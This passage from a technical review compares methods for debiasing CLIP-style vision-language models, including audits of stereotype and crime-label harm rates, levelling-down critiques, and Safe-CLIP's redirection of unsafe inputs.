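where $a$ runs over race, gender and age. The first term keeps the new vector close to the old one. $H_a$ is the classifier's error for attribute $a$, which training pushes up, and $m_a$ is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any group. Without the $m_a$ term, the correction could win by disguising women as men and men as women, which fools the classifier but leaves the groups just as far apart.

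A cropped face contains nothing that would make a caption fit one person better than another, so Seth and colleagues also built PATA, a set of 4,934 web photographs in 24 kinds of scene. Each scene comes with flattering and offensive captions meant to provoke a biased response, such as the flattering caption "photo of a law-abiding citizen" for race. These captions are closer to real stereotypes than general trait words, though the results are still averages of the gaps between groups.

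On FairFace with negative captions, DeAR reduced CLIP's gender skew from 0.36 to 0.14 and its race skew from 0.84 to 0.62. On PATA, the same measures fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 and from 0.69 to 0.64. The correction was trained on cropped faces, so it may miss cues from clothes and surroundings. It also removed some useful information, lowering accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 55.8% and on facial emotion recognition from 43.8% to 39.6%.

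DeAR can also move a bias from one group to another. In FLAVA, another vision-language model, positive captions favoured Middle Eastern faces before the correction and East Asian faces after it, and Max Skew rose from 0.31 to 0.37. Seth and colleagues attribute this to pushing the training too far and suggest giving race a lower weight.

A drawback of both projection and DeAR is that they remove gender even when the user asks for it or the picture plainly shows it. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a correction for text that names no gender, age or race. They used word lists to rewrite 170,624 captions about people from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For example, they turned "A woman is eating salad" into the neutral "A person is eating salad", plus one version for a woman and one for a man.

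A small network then adds a correction to the neutral caption's vector. The main loss is the standard deviation, across groups, of the cosine similarity between the corrected neutral caption and each group's version of the caption. It reaches zero when "a person" is equally similar to "a woman" and "a man". SANER needs no labels on photographs, because the word lists supply the groups.

The trained network processes every query, including those that name a gender, such as "a photo of a female doctor". It leaves these queries nearly unchanged because a further loss penalises changes to the vectors of the original captions, many of which name a gender. To check this, the team put the corrected text encoder into the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. When a prompt named a gender, all the pictures showed that gender. With the projection method, 58% of pictures did so for prompts naming women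 and 79% for prompts naming men.

SANER also reduced gender skew more than the two earlier methods for text. Gender skew for occupations fell from 0.337 to 0.145, so the more common gender's share of the results went from about 70% to about 58%. Prompt Array reduced the skew only to 0.299, and projection raised it to 0.374. Race skew for occupations fell from 0.574 to 0.457 with SANER and rose to 0.753 with projection. SANER had less effect on age skew for occupations, which fell only from 1.211 to 1.126. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 65.4% to 65.2%. The queries covered traits, occupations and activities, but did not include a set of stereotype words such as "terrorist".

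### Correcting both encoders

Correcting only the text vectors leaves gender in the image vectors, which can still affect the scores. In the two-dimensional case, the corrected caption is (0, 1). Suppose two photographs show a doctor equally clearly, and before rescaling the man's is (3, 4) and the woman's is (−1.17, 4), so his has the larger gender component. CLIP scales both to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96). The man's picture then scores 0.8 and the woman's 0.96, although the caption has no gender left. Removing gender from the image vectors too, before rescaling, would give both a score of 1.

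Correcting only the captions or only the images can also weaken good matches. The caption "a photo of a female doctor", at (−0.6, 0.8), has a score of 1 with an identical image vector. If a projection changes only the caption, the score drops to 0.8. Changing both restores it to 1, but a male doctor's picture then scores 1 as well, because the correction has removed the gender distinction.

Zhang and colleagues published a method of this kind, Joint V-L, in 2025. As Lian and colleagues describe it, the method first aligns the bias in the image and text vectors, then trains a network with captions in which the group has been swapped. It needs photographs labelled by group.

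Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, tested Joint V-L on gender, age and race. Trained on UTKFace portraits, Joint V-L reduced gender skew from 0.114 to 0.048 on UTKFace and from 0.218 to 0.101 on FairFace, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (68.3% to 68.0%). On FACET, which has photographs of whole people in varied scenes, gender skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.456, so correcting both encoders did not solve the problem that DeAR had with scenes.

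Lian and colleagues' own method also corrects both encoders, but needs no training or photographs. For a caption such as "a photo of a doctor", GPT-5 writes a version for each group, such as "a male doctor", and several paraphrases of it, such as "a masculine doctor". The average of a group's caption vectors is its prototype, and the differences between prototypes give the attribute directions.

The method then splits any image or text vector $e$ into a part $e_\parallel$ along those directions and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to them. The corrected vector mixes the two:

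$$u=\alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the attribute completely, as ordinary projection does, while $\alpha=\lVert e_\parallel\rVert$ leaves the vector unchanged. The developer doesn't have to tune $\alpha$, because the formula sets it so that the fraction of the attribute that remains equals the damage as a fraction of its maximum. Damage is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors.

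For the caption (0.28, 0.96), this gives $\alpha\approx0.108$, so about 39% of the gender component remains. The gap between the male and female doctor in the first example shrinks from 0.336 to 0.129. The result hardly depends on the caption, because the formula always leaves about 38% of the attribute component when that component is small. Lian and colleagues call their solution Pareto-optimal because no other value of $\alpha$ would leave less of the attribute without changing the vector more, but a Pareto-optimal result can still be unfair.

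They also prove a limit on how much the match between a picture and a caption can change:

$$\left|\cos(u_I,u_T)-\cos(e_I,e_T)\right|\le\sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}$$

Here $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are the damage to the image and text vectors. The limit is loose. In the example the caption's damage is 0.015, and if the picture's were the same, the score could change by up to 0.35, while the scores of competing captions in CLIP often differ by a few hundredths. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the geometry of the space, not accuracy on any task.

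The measured losses were much smaller than that limit allows. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, gender skew fell from 0.203 to 0.118, and the right picture was among the first five results 90.4% of the time, down from 91.0%. On COCO, skew across combinations of gender and skin tone fell from 0.134 to 0.101, and search accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.1%. CLIP-clip reduced skew very slightly more on both sets but lost more accuracy.

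Gender skew on Flickr30K was 0.133 after correcting only the text and 0.134 after correcting only the images, so correcting both helped a little. The evidence that correcting only one side damages matching between images and text is weaker. The text-only projection method had the lowest search accuracy on Flickr30K, at 84.4%, but it also deletes content that the prompts share, so either factor could have lowered accuracy.

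The method leaves large differences in classification accuracy between groups. In a test that sorted celebrity portraits by hair colour, Lian and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with gender and age. For the worse-affected hair colour, the average difference between groups fell from 45.0 to 40.1 percentage points. Their tests cover classifying pictures of people, neutral searches and generating images from occupation names, but they report no results for stereotype words.

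### A correction for each query

The gender direction that separates a male nurse from a female nurse may differ from the one that separates a baby boy from a baby girl. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a new correction for each query, in two steps.

When a user searches for "a photo of a nurse", a small language model writes versions of the query for each group. BendVLM subtracts the original query's vector from each version's vector. These differences, together with the vectors of a few general prompts such as "a picture of a man", form the columns of $A$. BendVLM then applies the usual projection to get a partly corrected vector $z'$.

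The second step uses a reference collection of photographs with group labels. BendVLM finds the 100 pictures of men and the 100 pictures of women most similar to $z'$ and averages each set, giving $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. For two groups, the formula that the paper derives simplifies to

$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{z'\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

This correction is another projection. It removes the query vector's component along the difference between the average male and average female image vectors, calculated from images that match the query. The query is then equally similar to both averages. With more than two groups, a numerical solver finds the vector closest to the original query that is equally similar to every group's average. The model's weights and image vectors don't change, and a developer can skip the correction for queries that name a gender.

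Gerych and colleagues tested gender and race with negative words from So-B-IT, including "delinquent" and "terrorist". They took the first 500 results and measured Max Skew against each group's actual share of the collection. On FairFace, the results were:

| Method | Gender, smaller CLIP | Race, smaller CLIP | Gender, larger CLIP | Race, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.338 | 0.808 | 0.300 | 0.772 |
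| Projection | 0.520 | 0.808 | 0.155 | 0.744 |
| Projection with calibration | 0.606 | 0.797 | 0.166 | 0.717 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.553 | 0.086 | 0.462 |

Bias Prompts made gender skew much worse on the smaller model and roughly halved it on the larger one. A developer who tested only the larger model could have shipped the smaller one with a correction that increased its skew. BendVLM improved every figure, but its labelled reference pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, which gave it an advantage. It might help less if the reference pictures were portraits and the pictures being searched were holiday photographs.

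Gerych and colleagues also corrected gender in searches for hair colours and then measured race. Racial skew rose from 0.606 to 0.837 with BendVLM and to 0.877 with calibrated projection. The published table labels these figures as KL divergence, another measure of imbalance, but the two columns must have been swapped, since KL divergence can't exceed Max Skew. Without the first step, projection along text directions, racial skew was 0.594, so that step seems to cause the rise. With Prompt Array, by contrast, training on gender also reduced racial skew. The two studies used different methods and different words, so a developer can't assume that correcting gender will raise or lower racial skew.

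Han and colleagues' method, RG-TTA, also treats each query separately, but it first checks whether the query needs correcting. The check uses the picture $y^*$ that best matches the query $q$. If $S$ is the cosine similarity and $A$ is now a set of prompts that name groups, the correction switches on when

$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

For the query "a photo of a car", the best-matching picture matches the query far better than it matches "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man", so the correction stays off. For "a photo of a smart person", these scores are close, so the correction switches on.

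RG-TTA then briefly retrains the text encoder for that one query. It gives each candidate picture a reward, which is higher when a fixed and usually larger CLIP model scores the picture as a good match for the query. If the correction is on, the reward is lower for pictures that resemble an overrepresented group. For instance, if 70% of the candidates look male, a clearly male picture gets a penalty proportional to 0.7 − 0.5, and a clearly female one gets an equal bonus. After a few training steps that favour pictures with high rewards, the software ranks the results and resets the encoder. The method needs access to the weights and a labelled set of portraits to learn what each group looks like.

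The check prevents a large loss of accuracy. In one ablation, rewarding balance on every query without the check reduced skew to 0.149 but cut ImageNet accuracy from the original model's 68.3% to 54.0%. With the check, skew was 0.151 and accuracy was 70.4%. Most of the gain over the original model comes from using a larger CLIP model to supply the rewards. In the test on gender, accuracy was 70.4% with the larger reward model and 68.7% with one the same size as the original model, while skew was the same.

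On UTKFace, gender skew fell from 0.114 to 0.051 and race skew from 0.575 to 0.150. On FACET, where the other methods achieved little, gender skew fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew barely changed (0.744 to 0.742). Han and colleagues suggest that judging age depends on fine facial details, which are hard to see in photographs taken from a distance.

The correction switched on for at least 99.8% of queries on UTKFace and FACET and for 0.1% of ImageNet queries, so the check can distinguish searches for people from searches for objects. This is easier than recognising which searches for people invite a stereotype. The check sometimes fails when objects or scenery dominate the best-matching picture. A query takes 467 milliseconds with the correction and 111 without it, compared with 4.5 for ordinary CLIP. The tests used neutral queries about people, and the paper reports only group gaps.

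### Switching off units

The methods described so far treat the encoder's output as a whole. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, try to find the features that represent a group. Their method, DebiasLens, attaches a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of the image encoder, the text encoder or both. This small network rewrites each vector as a list eight times as long, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from it. An entry, or unit, often corresponds to something a person can name.

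Training the autoencoder takes portraits or captions but no group labels. Labels come in afterwards, when the software looks for units that are active for nearly all members of one group but not for the others. It picks the most active such unit for each group, sets it to zero and reconstructs the vector $\hat v$. The final vector is a mixture with the original $v$:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

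An and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6. The choice matters because the reconstruction loses information. On ten easy ImageNet categories, correcting the images reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5% with $\alpha=0.6$ and to 59.1% with $\alpha=1$.

As a control, the team switched off randomly chosen units instead. With $\alpha=1$ in the image encoder, race skew was 0.576 with random units off and 0.435 with the race units off. Age skew was 0.901 with random units off and 0.727 with the age units off, so the race and age units evidently do represent those attributes. But gender skew was almost the same with random units off (0.106) as with the gender units off (0.105). Since the original gender skew was about 0.2, nearly all of the improvement must come from passing the vectors through the autoencoder rather than from switching off the gender units. An and colleagues report more specific effects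 in the text encoder, where switching off the gender units reduced only gender skew.

Their results also suggest that correcting both encoders doesn't always work better than correcting one. For trait words on one CLIP model, gender skew was 0.071 when they corrected only the text, 0.142 when they corrected only the images and 0.111 when they corrected both. On a larger model, correcting only the images worked best. They corrected the two encoders separately, whereas Joint V-L trains them together, so these results may not apply to it.

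### Stereotype words and group gaps

An and colleagues compared several methods on the same CLIP model and FairFace portraits, using 25 of the stereotype prompts from the BendVLM study as well as ordinary traits, occupations and activities. The table shows gender skew. The figures for projection and SANER come from earlier papers.

| Method | Traits | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
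| No correction | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Prompt Array | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | not tested |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| DebiasLens, images | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DebiasLens, text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

A method that reduces skew for trait words does not reliably reduce it for stereotypes. Prompt Array, which was trained with ten trait words, nearly halved the skew for traits but reduced it by only 12% for stereotypes. Projection reduced the skew for traits but raised it for stereotypes. BendVLM and the text version of DebiasLens did well on both, so the evidence better supports using them in a search engine whose users may type words like "delinquent".

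These figures all concern gender, but several of the strongest associations that So-B-IT found concern race, such as the one between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist". The BendVLM study also measured race skew on those words, and BendVLM did best. Its race skew of 0.553 on the smaller model means the most overrepresented group still appeared about 1.7 times as often as its share of the portraits would suggest, down from 2.2 times before debiasing. The figure is an average over all the words, so it doesn't show whether "terrorist" still mostly returned Middle Eastern faces.

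The training objectives and formulas of these methods make scores more equal between groups, but none is designed to lower an insulting word's score for everyone. Even a perfect score would therefore leave part of the harm, because a search for "terrorist" would still return innocent people, in equal shares from each group.

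## Checking what debiasing left behind or made worse

Debiasing can make insulting labels more common even as it narrows the gap between groups. Al Sahili and colleagues found cases of this when applying Bias Prompts, Prompt Array and SANER to the models in their audit. They measured harm rate as well as Max Skew, which would not have shown the increase on its own.

### An audit before and after debiasing

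Al Sahili and colleagues audited six models on 10,954 FairFace portraits and on PATA's photographs of people in everyday scenes. Two are OpenAI's CLIP models, the small ViT-B/32 and the large ViT-L/14, both trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. The other four are OpenCLIP models in the same two sizes, trained on either 400 million or two billion pairs from LAION.

In the crime test, the model picks the best of 21 captions for each picture. Fourteen captions name a race and a gender, such as "a photo of a latino woman", and the other seven use the crime and non-human labels from OpenAI's 2021 probe. In the communion and agency tests, the model picks from 12 adjectives. Half are flattering, such as "friendly" and "powerful", and the rest are unflattering, such as "dishonest" and "meek".

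For the small CLIP model on FairFace, Bias Prompts had these effects on crime labels:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender skew | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Race skew | 1.81 | 2.95 |
| Share of all faces with a crime label | 8% | 28% |

The correction reduced gender skew but raised the number of people with a crime label from about 880 to about 3,090. A developer who checked only gender skew would miss this increase and call the correction a success. If half of the portraits show women, the figures imply that the rates for the two genders were about 5% and 11% before the correction and about 27% and 30% after it. The skew shrank because both rates rose steeply. The inequality between races also grew. In an average pair of races, the worse-treated group was 2.8 times as likely as the other to receive a crime label before the correction and almost four times as likely after it.

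In all 12 combinations of model and image dataset, crime labels became more common after debiasing with Bias Prompts. The share of FairFace portraits given a non-human label also rose on the large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, from under 0.5% to 3.4% (about 375 people).

The effect on skew was less consistent. On the large CLIP model, Bias Prompts cut race skew from 5.28 to 0.98 on FairFace but raised it from 1.54 to 4.76 on PATA. Gender skew on PATA rose from 0.20 to 3.47. A developer who had tested only on FairFace's cropped portraits would have expected race skew to fall on PATA's everyday photographs too.

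Al Sahili and colleagues ran Prompt Array and SANER only on OpenCLIP, on the grounds that CLIP's weights are closed. That reason is mistaken, since OpenAI published the weights and Berg and colleagues developed Prompt Array on CLIP. It does mean that a fair comparison of the three methods has to use OpenCLIP. These are the results for the small model trained on 400 million pairs, again for crime labels on FairFace:

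| Version | Gender skew | Race skew | Share with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| Bias Prompts | 0.47 | 1.75 | 14% |
| Prompt Array | 0.71 | 1.51 | 6% |
| SANER | 0.21 | 1.49 | 10% |

SANER had the lowest skew for both gender and race but raised the share of people given a crime label by about four percentage points. Prompt Array left that share almost unchanged but increased gender skew. On PATA, both methods left the share about the same or slightly lower, so neither had the large, consistent side effect that Bias Prompts had.

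### How a correction can spread an insult

Removing a group direction can give everyone the same bad label, as an invented example shows. Each vector in the example has three entries. The first stands for a person's group, the second for how much a picture looks like an ordinary portrait, and the third for something the pictures share with police mugshots, such as a plain background. A picture from group A is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and one from group B is (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The neutral caption is (0, 1, 0). The crime caption is (−0.8, 0, 0.6), so it is closer to the picture from group B.

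To correct the crime caption, a developer removes its first entry, which leaves (0, 0, 0.6), and rescales the result to length 1, which gives (0, 0, 1). The neutral caption has no group component and doesn't change. The scores are:

| Picture | Neutral caption | Crime caption before | Crime caption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.48 | −0.096 | 0.64 |
| Group B | 0.48 | 0.864 | 0.64 |

Before the correction, only group B gets the crime label. Afterwards both groups do, because 0.64 is higher than 0.48. The correction works as intended, since a person's group no longer affects any score, and Max Skew is 0. But if the groups are the same size, the harm rate doubles from 50% to 100%.

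Rescaling causes the damage in this example. Without it, the crime caption would score 0.384 for both groups, and neither would get the label. If $b$ is the part of a caption's vector along the group direction, rescaling multiplies the rest by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b^2}}$$

For the crime caption, $b$ is −0.8 and the factor is 1.67, while a caption with $b = 0.1$ would gain only 0.5%. Rescaling therefore gives the biggest boost to the captions most strongly linked to a group, which are often the stereotyped ones.

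Real captions probably have much smaller group components than this, so something else may explain more of the audit's result. For a portrait of an Indian woman, "a photo of an indian woman" usually scores higher than "a photo of a criminal" because it names her race and gender correctly. Al Sahili and colleagues applied the projection to all 21 captions, so it also weakened the match between portraits and their correct captions. Prompt Array adds tokens only to the captions under test, and SANER largely preserves captions that name a group, which may be why crime rates changed less with these methods. The audit didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the rise could be much smaller, or absent, in a service whose labels never mention race or gender.

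### Training data, size and the audit's weak spots

Al Sahili and colleagues also used the six uncorrected models to study how training data and model size affect bias. These are the crime results on FairFace:

| Model | Training pairs | Gender skew | Race skew | Share with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
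| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.30 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% |

They conclude that the source of the data matters most and that bigger models and bigger collections are not automatically fairer. The crime results support the second conclusion well. With a larger encoder, race skew rose in five of six comparisons across the two picture collections. Gender skew fell in CLIP but rose in three of four comparisons in OpenCLIP. Expanding LAION to two billion pairs raised skew in six of eight comparisons, although the share of people given a crime label stayed the same or fell slightly. Some of the high skews may be noise, since a 3% rate is only about 330 portraits spread over seven races.

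The effect of the data source is harder to establish because the paper contradicts itself. According to the abstract, LAION data leads to less gender skew and more race skew than OpenAI's data, but the results section describes the LAION models as more gender-biased. For crime labels, the LAION models had higher gender skew in three of four matched comparisons and lower race skew in three of four, so the abstract reverses both differences.

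The paper's discussion also wrongly names the large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs as the one with the highest crime rate. On FairFace, that model is tied for the lowest rate and the large CLIP model has the highest. Some communion and agency percentages after debiasing are identical to two decimal places for different models, which looks like a copying error. For example, the reported share of faces given a negative agency label after Bias Prompts is 82.76% for both the small and the large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. The crime percentages have no such repeats, so they are safer evidence.

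The audit recommends giving priority to negative communion labels because they were the most common, reaching 62% of portraits for the small CLIP model. But half of the 12 adjectives are negative and none is neutral, so choosing labels at random would give a negative one half of the time, which makes the 62% less striking.

Al Sahili and colleagues checked how much their results depended on caption wording. Replacing "a photo of" with "an image of" or "portrait of" changed average differences in similarity by less than 0.02 and didn't change how the models ranked. The check doesn't cover the harm rate, which depends on which caption scores highest and can change when scores are close.

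Larger studies agree that increasing model size alone doesn't remove bias. Model size had no significant effect on bias in the 131-model audit by Ghate and colleagues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 models on three tests. The rank correlation between size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue and 0.05 on a test with several. Accuracy for the worst-off group was more consistently related to the size and quality of the training data. These tests concern errors caused by misleading cues, so they don't measure whether a larger model is less likely to call someone a criminal.

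### Correcting gender can worsen race

Hamidieh and colleagues used So-B-IT to compare OpenAI's CLIP with a version that Berg and colleagues had debiased for gender, and found a different kind of side effect. The debiased version had the least gender bias of the four models in the study but the most racial bias.

The team then examined race and gender together, using the words that CLIP linked most strongly with men. Debiasing narrowed the gap between men and women mainly for White people, especially on flattering words such as "ambitious" and "rich". It also moved these words closer to White people in general and further from Southeast Asians. Debiasing widened the gap between Middle Eastern men and women for "terrorist", which became even more strongly associated with the men and less with the women.

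Hamidieh and colleagues compare debiasing to whac-a-mole, because a model that can no longer rely on gender may rely more on race.

Their comparison can't show how much of the change debiasing caused, because the two models have different image encoders. The original splits images into 32-by-32-pixel patches and the debiased version into 16-by-16-pixel patches, so some of the difference in racial bias may have existed before debiasing. When Berg and colleagues compared the same model before and after debiasing, race skew fell, but they averaged over general trait words, which could hide a stronger link between one word and one group. A developer can check whether debiasing strengthened any such links in a particular model by running the So-B-IT words on it before and after.

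### Making every group worse off

In philosophy and law, "levelling down" means reaching equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this, mostly by accident, because researchers measure only the gap between groups. One of their legal examples is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them.

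Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college with a limited sports budget may have to cut funding for men's teams to fund women's teams properly. But making a cancer test miss more men does nothing for women. Similarly, labelling more White people as criminals doesn't help anyone who is Black. They propose setting a minimum standard for every group, then improving results for the groups that fall short.

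In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on celebrity portraits with a penalty for unequal results between men and women. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off one.

Their explanation is that large networks fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so the penalty has almost no gap to correct there, and the gap appears only on new pictures. Anything that makes the network worse in general can still shrink that gap, since a classifier that guesses at random treats all groups equally. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-off group. Bias Prompts changes captions without retraining a network, but a test that measures only gaps would miss the harm from either method.

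A recent benchmark makes the absence of such harm a formal requirement. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary classifier on seven image collections. Let $R_a$ be the average error for group $a$. A method does no harm if

$$R_a(\text{corrected model})\le R_a(\text{ordinary model})\quad\text{for every group }a$$

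The benchmark includes 90 combinations of a method and a picture collection. On the test pictures, both groups did worse than with the ordinary classifier in 39 combinations and better in 29. In nine, the disadvantaged group gained while the other lost, and in 13 the reverse happened. Results on the pictures used to choose a method's settings poorly predicted results on new pictures. One method, DFR, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven collections with the first set of pictures, but on only two with new ones.

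RandAugment, which randomly alters training pictures and wasn't designed to reduce bias, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven collections. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such methods first because they can improve fairness and accuracy together. The advice is reasonable, but in their own results the average gap between groups was slightly wider with RandAugment on five of the seven, as the group that was already ahead often gained more.

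The benchmark also includes SFID, a debiasing method for CLIP. When the task was to identify whether people in celebrity portraits had wavy hair, SFID narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 16.0 to 13.7 percentage points. But accuracy fell for both groups, from 67.4% to 66.4% for the worse-off group and from about 83% to 80% for the other. On FairFace, where the task was to recognise ethnicity, accuracy fell for both groups and the gap widened from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

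Larger generative models in the benchmark were not consistently fairer, either. Gemma 3's average gap was 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters, 2.1 with 12 billion and 3.2 with 27 billion.

All these tasks have correct answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure stereotypes or insulting labels. The same rule works for them if harm rates replace errors. For a set of harmful labels $E$, it becomes

$$p_g^{\text{after}}(E)\le p_g^{\text{before}}(E)\quad\text{for every group }g$$

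By the estimates above, Bias Prompts on the small CLIP model breaks this rule for both men and women.

### Losing ordinary usefulness

Debiasing can also make a model worse at matching images with text. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), who introduced Joint V-L in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, call this over-debiasing and found it with both Bias Prompts and CLIP-clip. They attribute it to treating images and text unequally, or to assuming that both contain the same bias. In their tests, CLIP's image encoder linked careers with men, while the significant associations in its text encoder concerned race and the link between gender and science.

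Methods with almost the same skew can lose very different amounts of matching ability. On the COCO photographs, CLIP-clip's skew was only 0.002 lower than that of Lian and colleagues' method, but it placed the right picture among the first five results 76.1% of the time, five percentage points less often. Zhang and colleagues propose a single score that combines bias with matching ability, which makes methods easier to rank. A developer still needs the separate figures, because a good combined score could hide a poor result on either.

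### Checks to run after debiasing

- Compare every group's rate for each harmful label before and after the correction, and reject the correction if any group's rate rises by more than chance could explain.
- Test the attributes that the correction did not target, and combinations such as race with gender. Include specific stereotype words like "terrorist", because averages over many words can hide them.
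- Use the same model, the same list of labels and the same kind of pictures as the finished product.
- Keep some pictures out of training and tuning, preferably from a different source, and use them for the final test.
- Measure ordinary search and classification accuracy, with a separate figure for the worst-off group. Check that a search for "a female doctor" still returns women.
- Repeat the bias test with slightly blurred backgrounds, as Hirota and colleagues recommend, and with different caption wording. If the improvement disappears, it probably came from the test pictures or the wording.

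## Removing harmful content from embedding models

Closing the gaps between groups does not stop a model from retrieving violent or sexual pictures. To make CLIP do this less, researchers mostly use redirection. They train the model to place an unsafe input near a safe one of similar meaning. Redirection lowers the number of unsafe results, but it can damage ordinary recognition and make unsafe material harder to tell from safe material.

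### How Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe inputs

Safe-CLIP was the first method of this kind for CLIP. Poppi and colleagues started from captioned COCO photographs and used a language model and an image generator to make an unsafe counterpart of each caption and picture. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 training examples, each with a safe picture $v$, its caption $t$, an unsafe picture $v^*$ and an unsafe caption $t^*$.

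Let $T_0$ be CLIP's original text encoder, $T$ the retrained one, and $c(t^*)$ the unsafe caption with its harmful content taken out. The aim is

$$T(t^*)\approx T(c(t^*))\approx T_0(c(t^*))$$

The first half of the condition means that the harmful part of a sentence no longer affects its vector. The second half means that the rest of the sentence stays where CLIP originally put it, so systems built around the old vectors, such as Stable Diffusion, keep working. The image encoders $V$ and $V_0$ must meet the same condition.

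Training combines four losses, two for redirection and two for preservation. One redirection loss pulls each unsafe item towards the old position of its safe partner:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos(T(t_i^*),T_0(t_i))+\cos(V(v_i^*),V_0(v_i))\right]$$

The other is CLIP's contrastive loss with the pairs changed. It matches each unsafe caption with the corresponding safe picture and each unsafe picture with the corresponding safe caption, and treats the other safe items in the batch as mismatches. The preservation losses have the same two forms but use only safe inputs. They keep each safe caption and picture near its original embedding and keep the two matched.

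Without preservation losses, redirection would also move safe inputs, because the same weights process both safe and unsafe ones. The preservation losses do nothing about unsafe inputs on their own. In a test that mixed safe and unsafe pictures, CLIP retrieved the safe picture paired with an unsafe caption 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a version trained without the redirection losses and 8.0% for Safe-CLIP.

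The contrastive terms matter too. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the method, tried training with cosine terms only. Unsafe captions then never returned a harmful picture first, but unsafe pictures always returned a harmful caption, a failure that testing only text queries would have missed. Stable Diffusion also produced pictures that had little to do with their prompts when it used this encoder.

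### Results with real pictures

Poppi and colleagues also tested Safe-CLIP on real photographs. They mixed 1,000 unsafe pictures from each of three sources with 10,000 randomly chosen items from LAION-400M, which they treated as safe. Two sources, the training data of the NudeNet classifier and a list of web addresses, supplied nudity and pornography. The third, SMID, is a psychology database whose unsafe pictures show, for example, harm and discrimination. The table gives the percentage of unsafe queries whose first result was unsafe.

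| Query and source | CLIP | DataComp | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, NudeNet pictures | 57.1 | 55.6 | 8.4 |
| Text, web pictures | 55.2 | 49.7 | 9.8 |
| Text, SMID pictures | 47.8 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| NudeNet picture, captions | 65.6 | 61.4 | 28.8 |
| Web picture, captions | 57.4 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| SMID picture, captions | 41.4 | 45.6 | 34.5 |

Safe-CLIP helped much more with text queries than with picture queries, and it helped least with SMID pictures. The paper claims a drop of more than 30 points for picture queries in all three settings, but the drop for SMID was about 7 points. The model trained on DataComp did only slightly better than CLIP on nudity and worse on SMID, even though DataComp had been filtered to remove NSFW material. Filtering the training data is therefore not a reliable substitute for changing the model.

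Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced fewer unsafe images with Safe-CLIP's text encoder. The rate fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, a set of real users' prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's unsafe captions, but those came from the same process as the training data, so I2P is the better test. The Safe Latent Diffusion method steers the generator while it produces an image. At the strongest of the three settings that Poppi and colleagues tested, the rate on I2P was 13.5% without Safe-CLIP and 13.0% with it.

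With Safe-CLIP's image encoder, the captioning model LLaVA also produced fewer NSFW captions. The share of captions classed as NSFW fell from 62.6% to 26.7% for NudeNet pictures and from 22.2% to 11.7% for SMID pictures.

### The cost in accuracy

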